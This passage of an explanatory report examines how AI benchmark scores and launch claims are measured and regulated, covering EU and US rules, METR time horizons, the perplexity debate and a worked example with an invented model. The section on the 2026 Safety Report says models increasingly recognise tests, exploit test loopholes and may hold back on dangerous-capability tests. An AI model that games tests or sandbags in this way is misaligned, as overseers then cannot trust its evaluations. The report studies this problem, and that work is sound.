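Lawmakers can also write tests into rules in advance, so that they do not have to respond to each announcement. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, does this cautiously. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and Article 51 lets regulators identify such models with technical tools, including benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but it names no benchmark and sets no passing score.

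Benchmarks have a supporting role. The European Commission can add a model below the threshold to the group based on criteria that include its benchmark results, size, autonomy and number of users. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model should not be in the group. The Commission can also change the threshold and add benchmarks as the technology develops. For high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, Article 15 separately requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness.

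Leaked questions and generous grading can't affect a computing threshold, but it counts only the computing used to train a model, not the computing the model uses to answer. The preview of o3 rose from 75.7% to 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 entirely by using more computing to answer, so both results would have counted the same under the threshold. The Commission would have to notice such a gain through the other criteria.

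Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gives benchmarks a much larger role. It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process and use it to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing and names no company or model.

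Keeping the benchmark secret protects it from contamination and keeps attackers from learning what the government worries about, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks resemble real attacks. In August 2026, Axios reported that the administration meant to keep the voluntary framework unpublished too (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) discussed reports that the government had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. If those reports are right, the public will have to rely more on companies' announcements, even when officials hold independent results.

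### How the 2026 Safety Report describes the limits of testing

The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, is more skeptical of tests than Bengio's note on o3 was. It warns of an "evaluation gap" between models' performance in tests before release and their performance in use. Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities as "jagged" because leading systems answer expert science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture or recover from simple mistakes in a long task. An official who knows only the best scores would overestimate such a system.

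They also report that it had become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test, so testers might miss a dangerous capability before release. A high score on a dangerous task is strong evidence of the capability if the model really completed the task, but a low score is weaker evidence of safety because the model may have recognised the test and held back.

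The report stated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Only two months later, Mythos completed a 20-hour attack simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. The results don't conflict, since the tasks differ and three successes in ten is far from reliable, but an official who remembered only the half-hour figure would have been badly unprepared for the Mythos result.

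In October 2025, Bengio and his co-writers published an early update to the first edition. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explains that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report. But more frequent updates leave less time for review. The note on o3 was one such update, written before anyone could test the model that OpenAI later released.

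## Proposals for more representative reporting

Many proposals for better reporting would supply the kind of detail missing from Bengio's note on o3. Some researchers want to improve the tests themselves, and others want a single measure of progress that the public can follow.

### Better tests

A test score can't support a claim about an ability the test doesn't measure. To see how well researchers design their tests, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and an AI model narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts chose the final 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

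They found that 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but researchers disagree about 47.8% of those definitions. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their tasks at random from a defined set. About half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that the test measured the intended ability, and 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations, each with a checklist:

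| Recommendation | What a benchmark's designers should do |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | State what the test covers and leaves out, and score its parts separately |
| Measure only that ability | Check whether the answer layout or other side skills change the score |
| Choose representative tasks | Sample from a defined set of tasks, and include reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused questions | Compare scores on the old and new tests and explain any changes |
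| Prepare for contamination | Search for leaks and keep some questions back |
| Use statistics | Report the number of questions and the margin of error |
| Analyse the errors | Find out whether models fail for lack of the ability or for another reason |
| Justify the test | Explain how the tasks relate to the ability and to real uses |

As an example, Bean and colleagues applied the list to GSM8k, OpenAI's school mathematics benchmark, which did fairly well. OpenAI had commissioned new questions, had people check them and explained what the test was for. But it had not measured reading comprehension separately from reasoning or analysed the models' errors. The researchers judged GSM8k a generally valid test of school mathematics and wanted more clarity from anyone who used it to make claims about "logical reasoning".

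Designers can use the checklist while choosing tasks, and buyers or officials can apply it to an existing benchmark. The checklist can't stop a company from quoting only its best scores. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, though launch announcements often feature them. The review's percentages are approximate, because when two experts read the same 46 papers, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

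The Oxford Internet Institute's press release for the review, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), omitted a qualification. It stated that around half of the benchmarks aimed to measure abstract ideas "without clearly defining what those terms mean". In the review, about 22% of benchmarks had no definition and another 37% had a contested one. A contested definition can still be clear, as when a paper clearly defines "reasoning" but other researchers prefer a different definition.

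### Claims that match the evidence

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a good test. In its brief for policymakers, Stanford HAI suggests asking of any announcement exactly what the company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. Some claims are about things a test can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, while others are about abstract qualities such as intelligence. A high arithmetic score supports the claim that a model can be used as a calculator, but not the claim that it is intelligent.

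The brief's main example is GPQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions. A high score shows that a model can answer questions of this kind. A company would need further evidence to show that the model has "graduate-level reasoning", a phrase the brief attributes to Anthropic. The company could show, for instance, that the model does as well on new problems without answer options.

An official can ask the three questions without running any tests, but the answers show only whether a company has supported its claim, not whether the claim is true. In September 2025, Stanford HAI warned that solving Olympiad problems would not prove expert-level mathematical reasoning. This was correct, but AI systems solved many open research problems within about a year, so an official who had treated the unsupported claim as false would have been badly wrong.

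The questions are just as useful for checking claims that AI has failed. The MIT project's figure that 95% of company pilots fail covered only one type of tool and counted companies that had never run a pilot. Anyone reporting the figure would have learned this by asking what the project had tested.

### Scores with an audit trail

Even a modest claim can rest on a faulty score. Ganhotra proposes that leaderboards publish an audit trail with every score. The trail would record how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the automated tests require, how the testers limited leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, it would also give the score on those alone.

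Removing flawed tasks from a benchmark can raise scores as well as lower them. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) cites an automated audit that found problems in over a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Removing those tasks raised the average score by 9.9% and changed the rankings.

*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) shows how researchers can check whether benchmark tasks or their solutions have leaked online. The team picked 20 programming tasks in a fixed random order and ran two web searches for each, one for the task's identifier and one for a distinctive phrase from its description. They checked whether the top ten results led to the task or its official solution. They treated a hit only as a lead until someone had examined the original page, and they recorded "unknown" when evidence was missing instead of assuming that the task had not leaked.

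Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported that the model scored 73.1% on its Expert-SWE benchmark, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about how it had chosen or checked the tasks. If there were 100 tasks and the two results were independent, the 4.6-point gain would have a margin of error of about 13 points. With 2,000 tasks, it would be about 3 points. Readers who don't know the number of tasks can't tell whether the gain is more than chance.

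Error bars would also discourage people from reading too much into small leads. *Coding Agents Have Converged* compared 29 pairs of entries at the top of SWE-bench Verified and could not reliably separate the two entries in any pair. Suppose only one of two agents succeeds on 50 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Even if the agents are equally good, those 50 tasks will seldom split 25 to 25. One agent needs to be ahead by about 14 tasks, or 2.8 percentage points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. But error bars reflect only chance variation, so a badly contaminated test can still have a very small margin of error.

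Companies could publish the prompts, tools, number of attempts and spending limit beside each score, which would let outsiders repeat the test and see what it cost. Readers could also see when two companies had used different settings, though this wouldn't make their scores comparable.

If a company published the ratings of every version it tested, readers could see how widely the ratings vary and estimate how much of the top version's lead is due to luck. They can't do this when the company publishes only the winner's rating.

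Companies could also name their tests, scoring rules and number of attempts before testing begins. A good result on a test named beforehand is much stronger evidence than one picked out afterwards. Medical researchers already register clinical trials in advance for this reason. A company could get round the rule by rehearsing in private and naming only tests on which it expected to do well. To prevent this, an outside organisation would have to choose the tests or write new questions.

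AI developers have little reason to adopt these rules if doing so loses them customers to rivals that publish only good news. Their customers may have more influence. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers which found that companies now routinely consider outside benchmark scores when they choose a model. Those buyers could disregard scores that lack an audit trail.

### Time horizons and capability levels

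Most people will never read an audit trail, so some organisations try to express progress in terms that the public can understand. METR's time horizon does this by comparing AI with the time people need for a task. METR first times skilled people on a set of programming and research tasks. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR then runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. In simplified form, the curve is

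P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance of success is 50%. If the horizon is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with anything that takes a person less than two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is more useful to someone who needs reliable work.

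The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newer models have far longer horizons. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error (METR, 2026), which suggests that the measure doesn't depend heavily on the exact tasks.

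In a note on the limits of its time-horizon estimates, METR (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, so the true value behind a four-hour estimate could be anywhere from two to eight hours. The error is larger for the best models because few of the tasks are hard enough for them. METR thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

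The type of task affects a model's time horizon even more than measurement error does. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies a similar method to areas such as self-driving cars and computer use, though the data for many of these are less robust. Time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. Longer tasks also tend to require more specialised knowledge, so the measure doesn't isolate how long a model can keep working. Time horizons are most useful for following progress in programming over several years. Epoch AI uses them as one of four measures for judging whether AI progress has sped up.

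The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, takes a broader approach in its AI Capability Indicators. The first version, from June 2025, has nine scales for abilities such as language, problem solving, social interaction and handling objects. Each scale has five levels, with full human ability at the top. Experts describe what a system must do to reach each level, then use benchmarks and their own judgement to rate the best current systems.

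With nine ratings, an official can see that AI is further ahead in language than in handling objects, which a single score would not show. But each rating has only five levels, so a model can improve a great deal without changing its rating. Experts also need time to agree on each rating, and the 2025 ratings predate the 2026 results.

Another OECD paper, on how AI may develop by 2030, uses task length instead. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) reports that the OECD paper examines how long a task AI can complete at a given success rate in science, software, web browsing and robotics. The OECD presents its projections as illustrations, not predictions.

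### The dispute over perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and requires no list of tasks. He also wants developers to agree not to pass certain limits until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he hoped the field could agree to common limits.

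A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its average loss over *N* tokens is

L = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

and its perplexity is e^L. A lower number is better. OpenAI tests its models on company code that it has kept out of their training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 at the point where OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematics problems. These correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. In other words, the newer model was about as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.1 equally likely tokens.

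The measure avoids several problems with milestones, since nobody selects tasks on which a model does well and the test code isn't public. It can also reveal a trend that separate announcements would hide. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models and finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. The new rate rests on less than a year of data. OpenAI concedes that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the loss may explain the shape of the trend.

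Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set limits. The main one is that it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Models then go through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good answers and teaches them skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

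*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Loss can also hide years of progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), published on Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. Anyone who judged OpenAI by loss alone would have seriously underestimated what its models had learned to do.

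In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress perplexity misses. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did among the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), so roughly half of the progress did not show up in perplexity. Ivanov isn't sure this also holds for the leading companies' private models.

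Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that could never produce the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one or disagree about whether an unusual training method counted as cheating.

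Even honest loss figures are hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose one model divides a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, for a total of 200, and another divides it into 320 tokens with an average loss of 0.65, for a total of 208. The second looks better per token but predicts the passage slightly worse. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would make the figures comparable if both companies used the same text, but each tests its models on its own private code.

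Kaplan's third objection is that if companies are not allowed to improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than some headlines suggest. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) presents perplexity as one limit for everything, but Pachocki had written of limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and acknowledged that perplexity does not reflect later training and is hard to compare across companies. Kaplan would keep tracking loss and add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues consider the proposal incomplete but support it if a reasonable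 outside party judges whether companies comply.

Perplexity is also hard for the public to interpret, because nobody can tell from a loss of 0.76 whether a model can prepare a tax return. It works best as one of several trends that specialists watch. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers measures that are easier to understand, including how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee its agents. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures. Without such access, the public would have to trust each company's own reports.

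### Cost, expertise and secrecy

Better tests cost money, and they become less useful as models approach the maximum score. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the best score rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the highest score a model can legitimately achieve at about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores, and researchers have to write harder tests to replace it.

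Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that each replacement costs more than the last. In their model, a question's power to separate the best systems is

φ(θ − *c*)(1 − *z*)

where θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best systems and *z* is how far the question has leaked or developers have trained for it. The function φ is largest when θ and *c* are equal. If all the leading models solve 85 of 100 questions and all fail another five, only the remaining ten questions help to rank them. Few people can write and check questions at that level.

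They also argue that private companies will spend too little on tests. Suppose a good benchmark costs $2 million to build and is worth a total of $10 million to its users, but its maker can earn only 10% of that value. The maker would lose $1 million, so nobody would build it without public money or a donor.

The case for public funding is strong, but Esposito and Zhang assume, rather than measure, that costs rise ever more steeply. Their evidence on experts' pay comes from micro1, a company that supplies such experts and would benefit from more spending on them. In some fields, testers don't need to invent difficult questions. Mathematics, for example, has many open problems, and software can check the proofs. The shortage is probably worse in medicine or law, where experts have to both write the tasks and judge the answers.

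Keeping questions secret keeps a test useful for longer, but then outsiders have to trust whoever runs it. *Benchmarking is Broken* proposes a compromise called PeerBench. Testers would publish a digital fingerprint of the questions and answers before the test, run every model under the same supervised conditions, and later release some of the questions. Anyone could then check the released questions against the fingerprint. In every round, the testers would retire some questions and add new ones.

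The fingerprint would prove that nobody had changed the questions after seeing the results, but not that the questions were fair or resembled real work. Outsiders could judge that only after the questions were released, when the headline might be months old. Esposito and Zhang similarly recommend secret questions, public procedures and independent oversight. Under this approach, American officials could publish how they choose and grade the tasks in the government's classified tests of AI models without revealing the tasks.

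Any of these measures could also lead to misleading headlines. If investors start to reward long time horizons, developers will train for tasks like METR's, and the horizon will grow faster than models' usefulness does. Regularly adding new tasks would slow this down. Publishing two or three measures together would also help, since a company would find it harder to raise all of them without making a better model.

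### A launch claim rewritten

Suppose that a company announces: "Corvid 3 outperforms professional bookkeepers, with a record 92% on a leading accounting benchmark." Both the model and the figures are invented. A representative report would put the score in context:

| What readers need to know | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| Tests | It named 12 benchmarks before testing. Corvid 3 set a record on 4. |
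| Versions | It tested five and released the best. The other four scored 86% to 91% on the accounting benchmark. |
| Setup | One attempt per question, with spreadsheet software but no web access, at a cost of $2 per question. |
| Benchmark score | 368 of 400 questions correct, or 92% (margin of error: 2.7 points). |
| New questions | 174 of 200 correct, or 87% (margin of error: 4.7 points). An outside firm wrote them after training ended. |
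| Comparison group | 60 bookkeepers with at least five years' experience averaged 85% on the new questions, using the same software. |
| Real work | Reviewers accepted 31 of 50 sets of monthly accounts from Corvid 3 and 44 of 50 from bookkeepers, without knowing who had prepared them. |
| Time | Bookkeepers took three hours to prepare each set. Reviewers took 15 minutes to check one and another 25 to correct one of Corvid 3's rejected sets. |

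An accurate headline would be "Corvid 3 matches experienced bookkeepers on test questions but makes more mistakes in monthly accounts". The 87% is the right score to compare with the bookkeepers' score, because they and Corvid 3 answered the same new questions. The fall from 92% might reflect leaked questions, but it could also be chance, since the five-point difference has a margin of error of about 5.4 points.

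Reviewers accepted 62% of Corvid 3's accounts and 88% of the bookkeepers'. This 26-point gap in real work has a margin of error of about 16 points, so it is too large to be due to chance. The original claim was therefore wrong about the work that customers would pay for.

But the report also gives customers a better reason to buy the model than the original announcement did. With Corvid 3, a set of accounts needs 15 minutes of checking and, 38% of the time, another 25 minutes of correction. That averages about 25 minutes of human work, compared with more than three hours without the model. A firm that heard only that the model had lost to bookkeepers would not know about this saving.

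Comparing real work would be cheap in this case, at about $7,000. Preparing 50 sets of accounts by hand would take 150 hours and checking all 100 sets would take another 25, at $40 an hour. For projects that take a person a month, 50 human versions would take about 8,000 hours. The company might test only ten projects instead, but an acceptance rate of about 60% would then have a margin of error of 30 percentage points.
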